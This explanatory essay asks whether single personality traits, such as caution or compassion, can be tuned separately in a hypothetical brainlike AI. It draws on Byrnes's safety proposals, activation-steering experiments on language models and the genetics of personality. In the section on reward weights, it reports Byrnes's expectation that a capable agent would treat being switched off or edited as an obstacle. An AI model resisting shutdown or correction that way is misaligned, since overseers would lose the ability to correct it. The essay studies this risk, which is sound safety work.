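# Adjusting single personality traits in brainlike AI

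## What would it mean to adjust one trait in a brainlike AI?

Brainlike AI is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that would learn from experience using algorithms like the brain's, guided by a built-in reward function. Adjusting a trait in such a system would mean changing one stable pattern in its behaviour, such as how cautious or generous it is, without changing its other traits or its abilities. Some researchers expect brainlike AI to be built, and a few of them hope to make it safe by giving it a version of the human social drives that keeps compassion and leaves out spite. They are assuming that parts of a personality can be changed separately.

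Psychologists most often describe human personality using five broad traits, the Big Five. Extraversion covers sociability and energy, agreeableness covers warmth and cooperation, and conscientiousness covers order and self-discipline. Neuroticism is the tendency towards anxiety and low mood, and openness is interest in new ideas and experiences. Each trait summarises how a person behaves across many situations, and is usually scored by questionnaire. Narrower patterns such as caution, jealousy and empathy are traits in the same sense. When a designer tries to change one trait and another trait or ability also changes, the second change is a side effect.

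### Reward, value and behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, and a reward function scores the result with a number. The agent uses many of these scores to learn values, which are estimates of how much reward will follow from a given situation or plan. It behaves in whatever way it estimates will bring the most reward. The designer writes the reward function, while the agent's values and behaviour develop through its own experience.

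Suppose a robot can cross an icy yard or walk around it. Crossing saves time worth 1 point, and a fall loses 10 points. The robot has to learn the probability of a fall, and it crosses when its estimate is below 10%, because the expected loss is then less than 1 point. If the designer raises the penalty to 20 points, the robot crosses only when its estimate is below 5%. But a second robot that keeps the 10-point penalty and learns on an unusually slippery yard will also walk around. An observer would call both robots cautious, although the designer changed only the first one's reward function.

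Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, is the main advocate of applying this picture to the brain. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he describes the brain as running a form of model-based reinforcement learning that no one has yet invented in software. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do anything human minds can.) "Model-based" means that the agent also learns a model of the world and uses it to predict the results of a plan before acting. The brain's reward function makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and Byrnes argues that all human desires, including those for friendship and justice, grow out of it directly or indirectly. As an extreme case, he says that if programmers set the reward in MuZero, a game-playing program, to zero at every step, it would make random moves forever and never develop any desires.

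A brainlike AI would likewise have a slot for a reward function in its source code, and programmers could put whatever they liked there.

### The learning system and the innate-drive system

Byrnes divides the brain in two. The learning system consists of the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, cerebellum and some other regions, and by his estimate it makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. It starts life producing nothing useful and learns everything from experience. The innate-drive system consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes fix most of its wiring, and it sends out the rewards and other signals that train the learning system. (Byrnes's own names are the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem.)

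Adam Marblestone explains in the magazine Asterisk why the division is attractive. Humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure. On Byrnes's theory, they learn different things largely because their innate drives reward different things.

The theory has to explain how a fixed drive can respond to something the genes could not have anticipated. Marblestone's example is the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. The hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of small learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one takes in activity from the learning system and learns to forecast one thing the innate-drive system is about to do, such as trigger tears or flight. Once a predictor has learned that a pattern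 of thought tends to come before distress, that pattern can set off the drive by itself. The drive can therefore become attached to "important scientist" through experience without containing that concept, and different experiences would have attached it to something else.

As evidence, Marblestone cites a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had built many specific instructions into those regions and left the cortex as a general-purpose learner. But it is fairly weak support for the rest of the theory, since those regions also control breathing, temperature and sleep, which might be enough to require many cell types. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details". Byrnes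 lists the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who would probably deny that the cortex learns from scratch. If they are right about humans, some of human personality may be in the cortex from birth, and copying the innate drives alone would not reproduce that part.

### The proposal to edit the human social drives

In *Two paths forward*, the twelfth post in his series on brainlike AI (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes describes two ways to make such a system safe. In the first, designers would choose a specific goal for the AI and try to make it pursue that goal. In the second, they would build what he calls a "social-instinct AGI" by working out how the human social drives operate, editing them, and installing the edited set. Their confidence would come from knowing which innate drives had produced the AI's goals, whatever those goals turned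 out to be.

The first step is far from complete. In the next post, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes reports good progress on the human drives since he first wrote the post, but says "tons more work" remains. He thinks it is more realistic to hope to identify the fifth of the circuitry that explains most human social behaviour than to hope for a full account.

Byrnes would adjust single traits in the editing step, leaving out the drives behind schadenfreude, teenage rebellion, rage and lust for power. He believes the circuit behind schadenfreude and picking fights is separable from the one behind compassion for friends, so a designer could turn the first down to zero and raise the second, perhaps beyond anything found in humans. He also expects side effects. He writes that there may be ways around them, but that the situation is "a bit of a mess" and other pairs of good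 and bad drives may be impossible to separate. An earlier version of the post raised jealousy and the sense of fairness as one such pair.

David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly made a similar proposal in 2017 for what they called neuromorphic AI, meaning AI that imitates the essential computations of human thought. As Byrnes describes their plan, they too would first work out the human social drives and install them, then raise the AI in something like a loving family. But Jilk and colleagues suggested that social drives may be essential to the growth of intelligence. Byrnes doubts this, and points to high-functioning sociopaths, who reason and plan well with social drives unlike most people's. This example doesn't show that an agent could be intelligent with no social drives, because sociopaths, as he concedes, still take more interest in people than in objects. If Jilk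 and colleagues are right, weakening a social drive could make an agent less intelligent as well as colder.

*A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots* proposes that robots acquire helpful behaviour in stages. In its simulation, what an agent learned for one helpful behaviour carried over to another. This is useful for making an agent more helpful in general, but it is a side effect when the goal is to change only one behaviour. *Position Paper: Bounded Alignment* (2025) sets a deliberately low standard for brainlike agents. Their behaviour should almost always be acceptable to almost everyone it affects, which is about what people expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

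### Why a trait is not a setting

A setting is anything a designer can change directly, such as a number in the reward function. A trait describes what the agent does, so a designer can change it only through settings. There are several reasons to doubt that each trait has its own setting, with one number for caution and another for kindness.

One problem is vocabulary, because the learning system picks up words like "altruism" from a language and a culture, while the innate circuits are older than any language. Byrnes writes that nobody expects a one-to-one match between these circuits and the English words for emotions and drives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he uses himself as an example. He is unusually scrupulous about honesty, and he traces this to a non-social, innate dislike of being confused, combined with a drive to win the approval of others.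 This is introspection and proves little. Still, if it is even roughly right, a designer would find no honesty setting to adjust, and reducing the dislike of confusion for some unrelated reason might make the agent less honest.

Starting from the traits that psychologists measure raises the same difficulty, because a Big Five trait such as extraversion may not reflect the strength of any single innate drive. Byrnes agrees that much of the variation in human personality comes from differences in the strength of drives, but he argues, citing his essay *Heritability* (2025), that the relation is nonlinear and that different people are extraverted for quite different underlying reasons. He has used chess as an illustration. Suppose that many programs learn chess with slightly different reward functions. In a given position, some will try to lure out the enemy bishop and some won't. The reward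 function largely determines which ones do, but no single term in it corresponds to luring out the bishop, and programs with very different rewards can arrive at the same habit.

Behaviour also depends on experience. Byrnes's recipe for a well-disposed AI requires both suitable innate drives and suitable life experience. As evidence that a good upbringing isn't enough, he mentions people who raised wolves or chimpanzees lovingly from birth, with disastrous results. Humans have broadly the same drives, yet their ideas of a good life differ between cultures, and children who are severely neglected in their early years can differ far more. An AI would grow up without a human body and probably at a very different speed, so Byrnes warns against assuming that the same drives would produce the same behaviour in it.

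An agent can keep wanting something after the reward that taught it to want it is gone. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) explains that things that reliably predict a reward become rewarding themselves, which is how people come to pursue money or stamps. The paper gives the example of a Christian who helps the poor in order to follow God's word, loses the faith, and still believes that the poor deserve help. Herd and colleagues call such changes motivation drift. A designer who removes a drive before the agent has learned anything therefore prevents all the wants that would have grown from it, but removing the drive from an adult agent may leave many of those wants in place.

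### Four places to intervene

A designer could try to change a trait at four points. The table follows caution through each of them.

| Where the designer intervenes | What changes | How this could make an agent more cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weights, before learning | How much each innate drive counts in the total reward | A larger penalty for injury teaches the agent, from its first fall onwards, to avoid risky routes. |
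| Global learning parameters | Numbers that govern all learning at once, such as the learning rate | If bad surprises shift the agent's estimates further than good ones do, a single fall keeps it off the ice for a long time. |
| Activations, after learning | The internal activity of a trained network while it runs | A vector associated with caution, added to that activity, makes the agent hesitate for as long as the vector stays in place. |
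| Network weights, through further training | The strengths of connections that the network has already formed | Extra practice in which the agent earns reward for stopping to check builds a habit of checking. |

Byrnes considers the choice of reward function "by far our most important intervention point". In the simplest design the total reward is a weighted sum,

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ,

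where each *r* is the signal from one drive and each *w* is its weight. A designer can change one weight and leave the others exactly as they were, so at the level of settings the edit is perfectly clean. The traits are another matter. All later learning takes place under the new total, and a robot that never sets foot on the ice never learns to walk on it. The designer also has to wait for the result. Researchers today train an agent, look at what it does, switch it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this loop to break down once an agent can plan well enough to treat being switched off or edited as one more obstacle, so a method that is harmless on weak agents becomes dangerous on capable ones.

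The learning rate, usually written α, sets how far one experience moves an estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate).

If the old estimate for crossing the yard is 0 and a fall scores −10, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to −1 and a rate of 0.5 moves it to −5. In the brain, a similar role may be played by neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin, which are chemicals that affect many circuits at once. A parameter like this affects everything the agent learns, so the robot that stays off the ice for months after one fall might be just as slow to trust a person who had let it down once.

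A designer who changes activations can see the effect at once and undo it, but someone has to find the right vector first. Byrnes is sceptical about how far such inspection can go in a brainlike AI, which would contain millions of unlabelled learned entries and keep revising them as it ran. A vector that stood for caution one month might stand for something slightly different the next.

Continual learning also complicates further training. Byrnes compares the designers to parents, who often shape a child's behaviour at home, only for the grown child to adopt whatever habits suit life in a distant city. A robot may likewise lose the habit of checking everything twice if doing so brings it no reward at work.

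### What each field can contribute

Since nobody can run the experiment on a brainlike AI, the evidence has to come from systems that resemble one in some respect. Genetic studies measure real human personalities in very large samples. A person carries a genetic variant from conception, so its measured effect on a trait includes a lifetime of learning, much as the effect of a reward weight would. But a variant can alter hormones, receptors and cortical wiring together, unlike a designer's edit to one number. Genetic studies also cover only the range in which humans naturally vary, so they don't cover Byrnes's suggestion of compassion beyond that range.

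Drug trials can establish cause because experimenters randomly assign who gets the drug. They resemble changing a global parameter in adults who have already done most of their learning. Experiments on brain circuits come closest to editing a single drive. As Byrnes notes, researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate aggression, and others that coordinate parenting. But turning such a group on or off and watching a mouse for a few minutes falls short of measuring a trait, which has to be consistent across many situations.

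Small reinforcement-learning agents belong to the same broad family of algorithms as Byrnes's hypothetical AI. Experimenters know the agents' reward functions exactly and can retrain the same agent as often as they like with one weight changed. But an agent in a simple grid or game has very little personality in which a side effect could appear.

Language models, by contrast, behave in rich and varied ways, and researchers can measure dozens of their traits in an afternoon. But they are only a stand-in for brainlike AI. Byrnes argues that their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text, and that one cannot extrapolate from them to agents driven by reward. This is a serious objection when studying side effects. If a model becomes more flattering when someone makes it warmer, it may have learned that link from human writers, who often portray warm people as flatterers. An agent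 that had never imitated anyone could learn the link only from its own rewards. Experiments on language models can still show whether a large learned network can keep two traits separate, and how a designer might separate them.

How much the difference matters depends on which kind of AI people build. Marblestone points out that many AI researchers think sufficiently large language models will not need a brainlike design. If they are right, the experiments on language models are directly relevant to the systems people will use, and the mouse circuits matter much less.

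## How can we measure whether a trait moves on its own?

To find out whether one trait can be changed alone, a designer has to know how every setting affects every trait. This information can be put in a table called a sensitivity matrix, usually written *J*, with one row for each trait and one column for each setting. The number in row *i* and column *j* is the change in trait *i* when the designer raises setting *j* by one unit and leaves the other settings alone.

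A hypothetical agent might have two innate drives, one to avoid pain and one to win approval. The pain drive mostly makes the agent cautious, but also a little more helpful, because people on good terms with it are less likely to hurt it. The approval drive mostly makes it helpful, but also somewhat cautious, because mistakes are embarrassing.

| | Pain weight up by 1 | Approval weight up by 1 |
|---|---|---|
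| Change in caution | 1 | 0.5 |
| Change in helpfulness | 0.4 | 1 |

If the designer cuts the pain weight by one unit, caution falls by 1 and helpfulness falls by 0.4. Raising the approval weight repairs the loss of helpfulness, but it also brings back some caution, so the cut in the pain weight has to be deeper. The right combination is −1.25 for pain and +0.5 for approval:

caution: 1 × (−1.25) + 0.5 × 0.5 = −1

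helpfulness: 0.4 × (−1.25) + 1 × 0.5 = 0

Both drives affect both traits, yet caution has moved alone. Shared settings therefore don't by themselves prevent us from changing one trait alone, but they do mean that the same effect takes a larger change in the settings. Lowering the pain weight by one unit now lowers caution by 0.8 instead of 1. The 0.2 difference is the product of the two side effects, 0.5 × 0.4.

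### Measuring the matrix

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured a matrix of this kind in three language models. Their traits were 67 behaviours, such as concision and initiative, and their settings were steering vectors, one for each behaviour that they could reliably steer. They ran each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, with four answers per prompt at each strength. A separate model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4. Each entry of the matrix is the slope of a line through one behaviour's scores plotted against one vector's strength.

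The smallest effect this experiment could detect was about 0.1 points on the four-point scale, so an empty cell means that any side effect was probably smaller than that, but not necessarily zero. As a check, the team also steered with random vectors, which moved the scores by only about 0.007 points.

The matrix was also asymmetric. In one model, a vector for thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but a vector for disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Among the pairs with a clear effect both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs like this. Opposite signs help the designer, because correcting the side effect with the second vector also pushes the target trait further in the intended direction.

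The columns for reward weights would take much more work to fill for a brainlike agent, because the designer would have to raise at least one agent from scratch for every weight, and preferably several to average out differences in experience.

### When the cancellation fails

With a single setting, a designer can choose how far to move a trait but can't correct for its effects on other traits. In general, holding four traits fixed while moving a fifth takes five settings with different effects. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, built separate vectors for five traits of an AI agent, including autonomy, persistence and deference. All five mainly changed whether the model acted by itself or turned to the user. Ong and colleagues had about 50 working vectors per model, but their effects had only about five effective dimensions. That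 estimate gives more weight to large effects, so there are also weaker dimensions, but a designer would have to push much harder to use them.

Hard pushing is dangerous when two rows of the matrix are nearly parallel, so that every setting moves the two traits in almost the same proportion. Suppose the helpfulness row were (0.98, 0.5) instead of (0.4, 1). An exact solution still exists, but its weights are now −50 for pain and +98 for approval, which makes it too sensitive to error to separate the traits in practice. If the approval weight is just 1% too high, caution falls by 0.51 instead of 1, and helpfulness rises by 0.49 instead of staying the same.

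Chemical engineers face a similar problem when they try to change one output of a plant without changing another. In *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants*, Skogestad (1988) modelled a distillation column, which boils a mixture to separate it into a light product and a heavy one. Two flows controlled the purity of both products, and the most effective combination of flow changes had about 142 times as much effect as the least effective combination of the same size. When the flows were controlled exactly, the simulated controller could change one product without changing the other. When one flow was 20% too high and the other 20% too low, both outputs swung to about 6 before settling at their targets of 1 and 0. But when the controller adjusted a different pair of flows in the same column, 20% errors did little harm. A designer who finds that two traits almost always move together should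 therefore try adjusting other settings before concluding that the traits can't be separated.

The matrix also describes only small changes around the agent's present state. Ong and colleagues found that their scores changed roughly linearly with steering strength within the range that left the text coherent. The effect of Yap's vector for tool use, however, reversed as strength increased. The share of test scenarios in which the model made no tool calls rose from 38% without steering to 58% at strength 2, then fell to 26% at strength 3. At strength 3 the model made three times as many calls as it had without steering, nearly all of them web searches.

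Changing a reward weight can also make behavior jump. When the designer of the icy-yard robot doubles the penalty for a fall, a robot that estimates the risk at 7% stops crossing, while one that estimates it at 3% keeps crossing as before. One reason to measure a trait across many situations is that averaging smooths out these jumps.

The measured effect of steering can disappear when the context changes. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model chose the statements that best described it from a list about extraversion. Steering shifted its choices from one extreme to the other. But when the prompt also described a character, the model answered in line with that description at every steering strength.

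Finally, the matrix has rows only for the traits that someone measured. Suppose the invented agent also has an honesty trait, with the row (0.8, 0.2). The combination that lowered caution without changing helpfulness would also lower honesty by 0.9, and a designer who had tested only caution and helpfulness would miss this.

### The version from genetics

Plant and animal breeders have worked on the same problem for much longer. A breeder has no weights to adjust, and changes traits by choosing which individuals reproduce. In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande published the equation that most of the field still uses:

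response = *G* × selection.

The response is the change in each trait's average from one generation to the next. Selection is a list of numbers, one per trait, that measure how strongly each trait directly affects an individual's reproductive success. The matrix *G* describes the heritable variation in the population. Its diagonal holds the genetic variance of each trait, and the other entries hold the covariances, which are large when the genetic influences on two traits tend to vary together.

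If two traits each have a genetic variance of 1 and their genetic correlation is *r*, selection of strength 1 on the first trait changes it by 1 and the second by *r*. To hold the second trait still, the breeder also selects against it with strength *r*. The second trait then changes by *r* − *r* = 0, and the first changes by 1 − *r*². This is the same cancellation as in the invented agent, except that the two side effects are equal here, so their product is *r*². The remaining response is 75% at a correlation of 0.5 but only 19% at 0.9.

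*Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters* (Hansen and Houle, 2008) named these quantities and extended them to any number of traits. Conditional evolvability is a trait's response to a given strength of selection when the other traits are held fixed. Autonomy is that response as a fraction of the response when the other traits are free to change, which is 1 − *r*² for two traits. With more traits, *r*² becomes the squared multiple correlation, the fraction of a trait's genetic variance predictable from all the others together. If five traits all correlate at 0.5, each has an autonomy of 60%.

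Autonomy can be much lower when many dimensions must be held fixed. Hansen and Houle studied the wing shape of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, which varies genetically in 20 dimensions. They calculated how readily selection could turn it into the wing shape of each of seven related species if no other aspect of shape could change along the way. Autonomy ranged from 0.08 to 0.44. It can also be zero. Watanabe (2023) explains in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures* that this happens to conditional evolvability when the population has no independent genetic variation in the direction of selection. A breeder then has the same problem as someone adjusting an AI with too few settings.

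Hansen and Houle warn that these figures depend heavily on the choice of traits. Adding a trait can lower the autonomy of the others but never raise it. A high figure for three traits is therefore an upper limit on what a fuller list would give.

Conner, Karoly and colleagues (2011), in *Rapid Independent Trait Evolution despite a Strong Pleiotropic Genetic Correlation*, tested on wild radish how well the theory predicts what selection can do. The length of the flower's tube and the length of its filaments, the stalks that carry the pollen, had a genetic correlation of 0.85 due to pleiotropy, meaning that the same genes affected both. The formula predicts that when one length is held fixed, the other keeps 28% of its response to selection. Yet artificial selection quickly moved the two lengths in opposite directions.

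Evidence from natural populations suggests that genetic constraints matter more than this. Bolstad, Hansen and colleagues compared 24 populations of a tropical vine in *Genetic constraints predict evolutionary divergence in Dalechampia blossoms* (2014) and found that less evolvable flower traits had diverged less, particularly among traits that varied closely together. This puzzled them, because at typical rates of response a trait could double in size in 770 generations. A strong correlation seems able to shape long-term evolution in the wild without stopping a determined breeder. A designer is more like the breeder, and so has less reason to treat a high correlation as a barrier.

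### Why a correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment

Geneticists estimate *G* by observing how traits vary among relatives, while an experimenter estimates *J* by changing something and measuring the result. Lande's equation can predict what happens when a breeder picks parents, because each parent passes on its whole mixture of genes. A designer instead edits a single drive, and two traits can be correlated in a population for reasons unrelated to that drive.

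The way people choose partners can make two traits genetically correlated even when different genes influence them. *Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health* found that people with one mental health condition were about as likely to have a partner with a different condition as one with the same condition (the median correlations were 0.14 and 0.13). When partners have different conditions, their children can inherit a tendency to both through separate genes. According to *The genetic basis of major depressive disorder*, this process alone can account for many of the genetic correlations reported between depression and other psychiatric disorders. If so, altering a gene for one disorder need not affect the other.

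A low correlation can be just as misleading. One drive might make an agent both more cautious and more honest, while another makes it more cautious but less honest. If both drives vary equally and independently in a population of agents, their effects on the correlation cancel. Caution and honesty then look unrelated, even though editing either drive would change both traits.

Researchers can directly compare the two kinds of evidence in language models, because they can observe a model's ordinary answers and then intervene on the same model. Ong and colleagues found that a single pattern, roughly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation in the effects of steering. When they applied the same 67 scores to unsteered answers, the leading pattern explained only 9–10% of the variation. Anyone who studied only the unsteered answers would have badly underestimated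 how much the behaviours move together under steering.

Yap found a similar gap between predicting a single trait and changing it. He found directions in the model's activity that predicted its tool use and its attitude to risk, each explaining about 79% of the variance. Adding the tool-use direction made the model use its tools more, but adding the risk direction only suppressed what the model was already doing and didn't make it act more boldly.

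*Integrated phenotypes*, a review of how traits vary together in plants and animals, advises against inferring evolutionary potential from indices that only summarise correlations, because nobody derived those indices from a model of how traits respond to selection. For an AI designer, correlations are most useful for deciding which side effects to test for first.

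## What do genes show about changing one trait at a time?

Geneticists have found many correlations between human traits, and some evidence about their causes. People's DNA differs at millions of places, usually by a single letter. In a genome-wide association study, or GWAS, researchers look for the differences that correlate with a trait. For each of about 10 million variants, they plot people's trait scores against the number of copies they carry (0, 1 or 2) and fit a line, whose slope is the estimated effect of one copy. With so many tests, chance alone would produce thousands of apparent discoveries, so researchers count a variant only if a result that strong would occur by chance less than 5 times in 100 million.

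Earlier researchers tested a few candidate genes, such as one that regulates serotonin. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Genomics*, report that nearly all of those findings failed to replicate. The first GWASs of personality found almost nothing because they had only thousands of participants.

The largest study so far, *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2026), combined 46 groups of participants, with 611,037 to 1.14 million people for each Big Five trait. The researchers found 1,260 lead variants, each the strongest signal in its stretch of DNA, and 824 of them were new. Together, common variants explained 4.8–9.3% of the differences between people in each trait, or 9.3–13.3% when the questionnaire had typical reliability.

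Each genetic variant has a very small effect on personality. In the 2025 preprint of the study, *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study*, the median lead variant for extraversion moved a person from the 50th percentile to the 50.35th. The team estimated that a typical Big Five trait depends on about 16,000 independent variants. There is therefore no single gene for extraversion that a designer could copy.

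These associations could be misleading if people who share a variant also share a culture or a kind of upbringing. Comparing siblings largely removes this problem, because chance decides which of a parent's two copies each child inherits. Schwaba's team ran such comparisons on up to 50,725 people. They also combined each person's variants, weighted by their estimated effects, into a single score called a polygenic index. According to Nature's *Peer Review File*, the index predicted personality differences between fraternal twins almost as well as differences across the population (average coefficients of 0.158 and 0.165). For educational attainment, by contrast, the coefficient within families is only about 60% as large as the one across the population. After a referee asked for more caution, the team wrote that their tests rule out moderate or large distortions from family background, but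 not small ones.

### Two routes to pleiotropy

Pleiotropy, the association of one genetic variant with several traits, can arise in two ways. The variant may affect each trait separately, for example by altering a receptor that several brain circuits use, or it may change one trait, which then changes another.

The gene *CRHR1* may be an example of the first route. It encodes a receptor that helps control the body's stress response. In *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits*, Gupta, Galimberti and colleagues (2024) found that the gene's activity was associated with neuroticism and, in the opposite direction, with extraversion. However, *CRHR1* and several other genes lie in a long block of DNA that people tend to inherit whole. One gene in the block might affect neuroticism while its neighbour affects extraversion. That would look like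 pleiotropy in a GWAS, but editing either gene alone would change only one of the two traits.

Neuroticism and depression may be linked because one causes the other. Gupta and colleagues tested this with Mendelian randomization, a method that treats inherited variants as a natural experiment. If neuroticism causes depression, variants that raise neuroticism should also raise the risk of depression, and variants with larger effects on neuroticism should have larger effects on depression. They found evidence of causation in both directions. Schwaba and colleagues used similar methods on a range of behaviours and health outcomes and found 33 plausible causal links, including 24 from a personality trait to an outcome, such as from conscientiousness to a lower chance of taking up smoking. But Mendelian randomization assumes that the variants affect the outcome only through the trait being studied.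 Variants that affect the trait and the outcome separately break this assumption, and nobody knows how most variants linked to personality work.

Knowing how a setting affects two traits would help a designer choose a remedy for the side effect. If the setting acts on each trait separately, another setting may change only one of them. But if the first trait causes the second, any setting that changes the first will also change the second, and the designer has to compensate for that change or break the link between the traits. For example, the robot that avoids ice never learns to walk on it, whether a heavier penalty or a faster learning rate keeps it off.

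A gene can also affect a trait through other people. In *Heritability*, Byrnes retells a thought experiment by the sociologist Christopher Jencks about a society that starves and bullies red-haired children. Genes for red hair would lower IQ scores there. Sibling comparisons would confirm the effect, because red-haired children would score lower than their siblings, but the cause would be the mistreatment. There are hints of milder cases in real data. People whose genetic variants favour openness tend to move to cosmopolitan neighbourhoods by middle age, which may make them more open still. A brainlike agent could develop side effects in the same way. If an edit made it blunter, people might confide in it less, and it would then learn less about what they want.

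### The Big Five and psychiatric disorders

Researchers can use GWAS results to estimate the genetic correlation between two traits by checking how much the variants that raise one trait also raise the other, even if the traits were measured in different people.

Among the Big Five, these correlations are mostly small. They averaged 0.19 in the 2025 preprint, ignoring sign, and 82% of the DNA regions containing a significant variant were associated with only one of the five traits. Under the autonomy formula from animal breeding, a trait that has a correlation of 0.19 with another would keep 96% of its response to selection while the other was held fixed. Gupta and colleagues' strongest correlation was −0.51, between neuroticism and agreeableness, and either trait would keep 74% of its response if the other was held fixed.

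The 82% probably makes the traits look more separate than they are. A region counts as belonging to one trait if its effects on the other four were too weak to reach the threshold. The 2026 study found 706 lead variants for neuroticism but only 39 for agreeableness. Agreeableness had about half as many participants and weaker genetic effects, so many of the neuroticism variants may also affect it too weakly to detect.

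The preprint also reports that largely the same gene sets were involved in all five traits. When the team ranked gene sets by their involvement in each trait, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.72. The traits therefore seem to share largely the same biological mechanisms, yet they vary fairly independently. This is possible because each trait depends on a different mixture of small effects. Similarly, two drives that each affect both caution and helpfulness can be combined to change only one of those traits.

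Several theories link particular traits to particular neuromodulators, such as extraversion to dopamine and neuroticism to serotonin. The team found little support for these theories. Genes that are especially active in dopamine and serotonin neurons were no more involved than those of many other cell types. Personality differences between people therefore don't seem to come mainly from one or two neuromodulators. But this is weak evidence about what would happen if someone changed a neuromodulator's activity much more than common genetic variants do.

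Genetic correlations with psychiatric disorders are often larger. Gupta and colleagues put neuroticism's genetic correlation at 0.80 with anxiety and 0.68 with depression. In the larger study, variants that raise neuroticism were associated with a higher risk of all ten disorders examined, while variants that raise agreeableness were broadly protective. Variants that raise conscientiousness were associated with a lower risk of neurodevelopmental disorders, a group that includes attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but a higher risk of compulsive disorders. A designer who tries to make an agent more orderly therefore has reason to check whether it has also become rigid.

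Openness had positive genetic correlations with nearly all of the disorders, which was surprising because surveys that compare people's openness with their diagnoses usually find no clear relation. *Personality Genomics* offers two related explanations. Some variants might raise openness in healthy people but stop doing so once a disorder becomes severe. Or a variant might bring an advantage in one trait and a disadvantage in another, which would fit the finding that close relatives of people with schizophrenia tend to be more creative than average.

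Differences in who volunteers for research could also play a part. Variants associated with openness are also associated with completing optional questionnaires, so studies may recruit an unusual selection of open people. Schwaba's team suspects that a similar bias explains another odd result, a genetic correlation of −0.20 between openness and conscientiousness, although the measured traits have a correlation of +0.08. Education tends to go with both traits, so people low in both are less likely to be in a highly educated sample. Those in the sample who are not very conscientious are therefore likely to be open. Alternatively, schooling might raise both traits even though genes tend to push them in opposite directions. If so, a designer would expect opposite side effects depending on whether they used the measured correlation or the genetic one.

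### Caution, empathy and jealousy

The evidence on caution is the strongest of the three, although researchers have mostly studied its opposite, a general willingness to take risks. In 2019 Richard Karlsson Linnér and colleagues published a GWAS of more than a million people that found 99 DNA regions associated with this general risk tolerance. Of these, 46 were also associated with adventurousness or with a specific kind of risk-taking, such as speeding, drinking or smoking. The genetic correlations between general risk tolerance and the risky behaviours were about 0.25 to 0.50. At that level, many people will inherit a tendency to drive fast without a tendency to drink heavily, so caution about driving and caution about drinking are partly separate traits.

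Gupta and colleagues found that risk-taking also had positive genetic correlations with extraversion and openness, traits that a designer might want to keep. If a similar link held in a brainlike agent, making the agent more cautious could make it less sociable and less curious.

A related study examined externalizing, a group of behaviours that reflect weak self-control, including drug use and the symptoms of ADHD. According to *Personality Genomics*, the study found 579 lead variants, 93% of which lay where earlier studies had found associations with other traits. The 82% for the Big Five comes from checking whether a region affects any of four other traits, while the 93% comes from checking against every trait anyone has studied by GWAS, including how quickly the heart slows after exercise. As with autonomy, a trait looks less independent when it is compared with more traits.

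Many variants affected all the externalizing behaviours in proportion, as we would expect if they acted on a general tendency, but some were much more selective. Variants near the gene *ADH1B* were associated with problem drinking and not with the other behaviours. This gene affects how the body breaks down alcohol, so it can change how much someone drinks without affecting their self-control. In contrast, variants near *CADM2*, which is involved in how connections between neurons change, were associated with risk-taking, adventurousness, ADHD symptoms, drinking and smoking. An edit close to one specific behaviour may therefore have fewer side effects than an edit to learning in general, though it also changes the underlying trait less.

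The main study of empathy is smaller. Varun Warrier and colleagues (2018) ran a GWAS of the Empathy Quotient, a questionnaire on which people rate their own empathy, in 46,861 customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe. No single variant passed the significance threshold, but common variants together explained about 11% of the differences in scores. Higher scores had a genetic correlation of 0.45 with extraversion, 0.32 with anorexia, 0.19 with schizophrenia and −0.27 with autism. The questionnaire mixes understanding what others feel with caring about it. A designer would want to know which of the two accounts for each correlation, since an agent could be good at one and poor at the other.

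Agreeableness, the Big Five trait closest to kindness, has the least consistent genetics of the five. When researchers compared genetic effects across countries, age groups and questionnaires, the average correlation was 0.72 for agreeableness and 0.90 for the other four traits. *Personality Genomics* suggests a possible reason with a hypothetical example. If Americans consider sarcasm more disagreeable than the British do, genetic variants that make people sarcastic will lower agreeableness scores more in American data. Similarly, an edit that makes an agent seem kind to one group of users may have a different effect on another.

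Only twin studies have examined the genetics of jealousy. Tom Kupfer and colleagues (2022) surveyed about 7,700 Finnish twins and their siblings about romantic jealousy. They attributed 29% of the differences between people to genes, and the rest to experiences that siblings don't share and to measurement error. People who disapproved of casual sex tended to be more jealous, and shared genetic influences explained much of that link. But without a genome-wide association study (GWAS) of jealousy, nobody can compare the genetic variants linked to it with those linked to hundreds of other traits. Genetics therefore provides very little evidence about what else would change if a designer removed jealousy.

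### Selecting foxes for tameness

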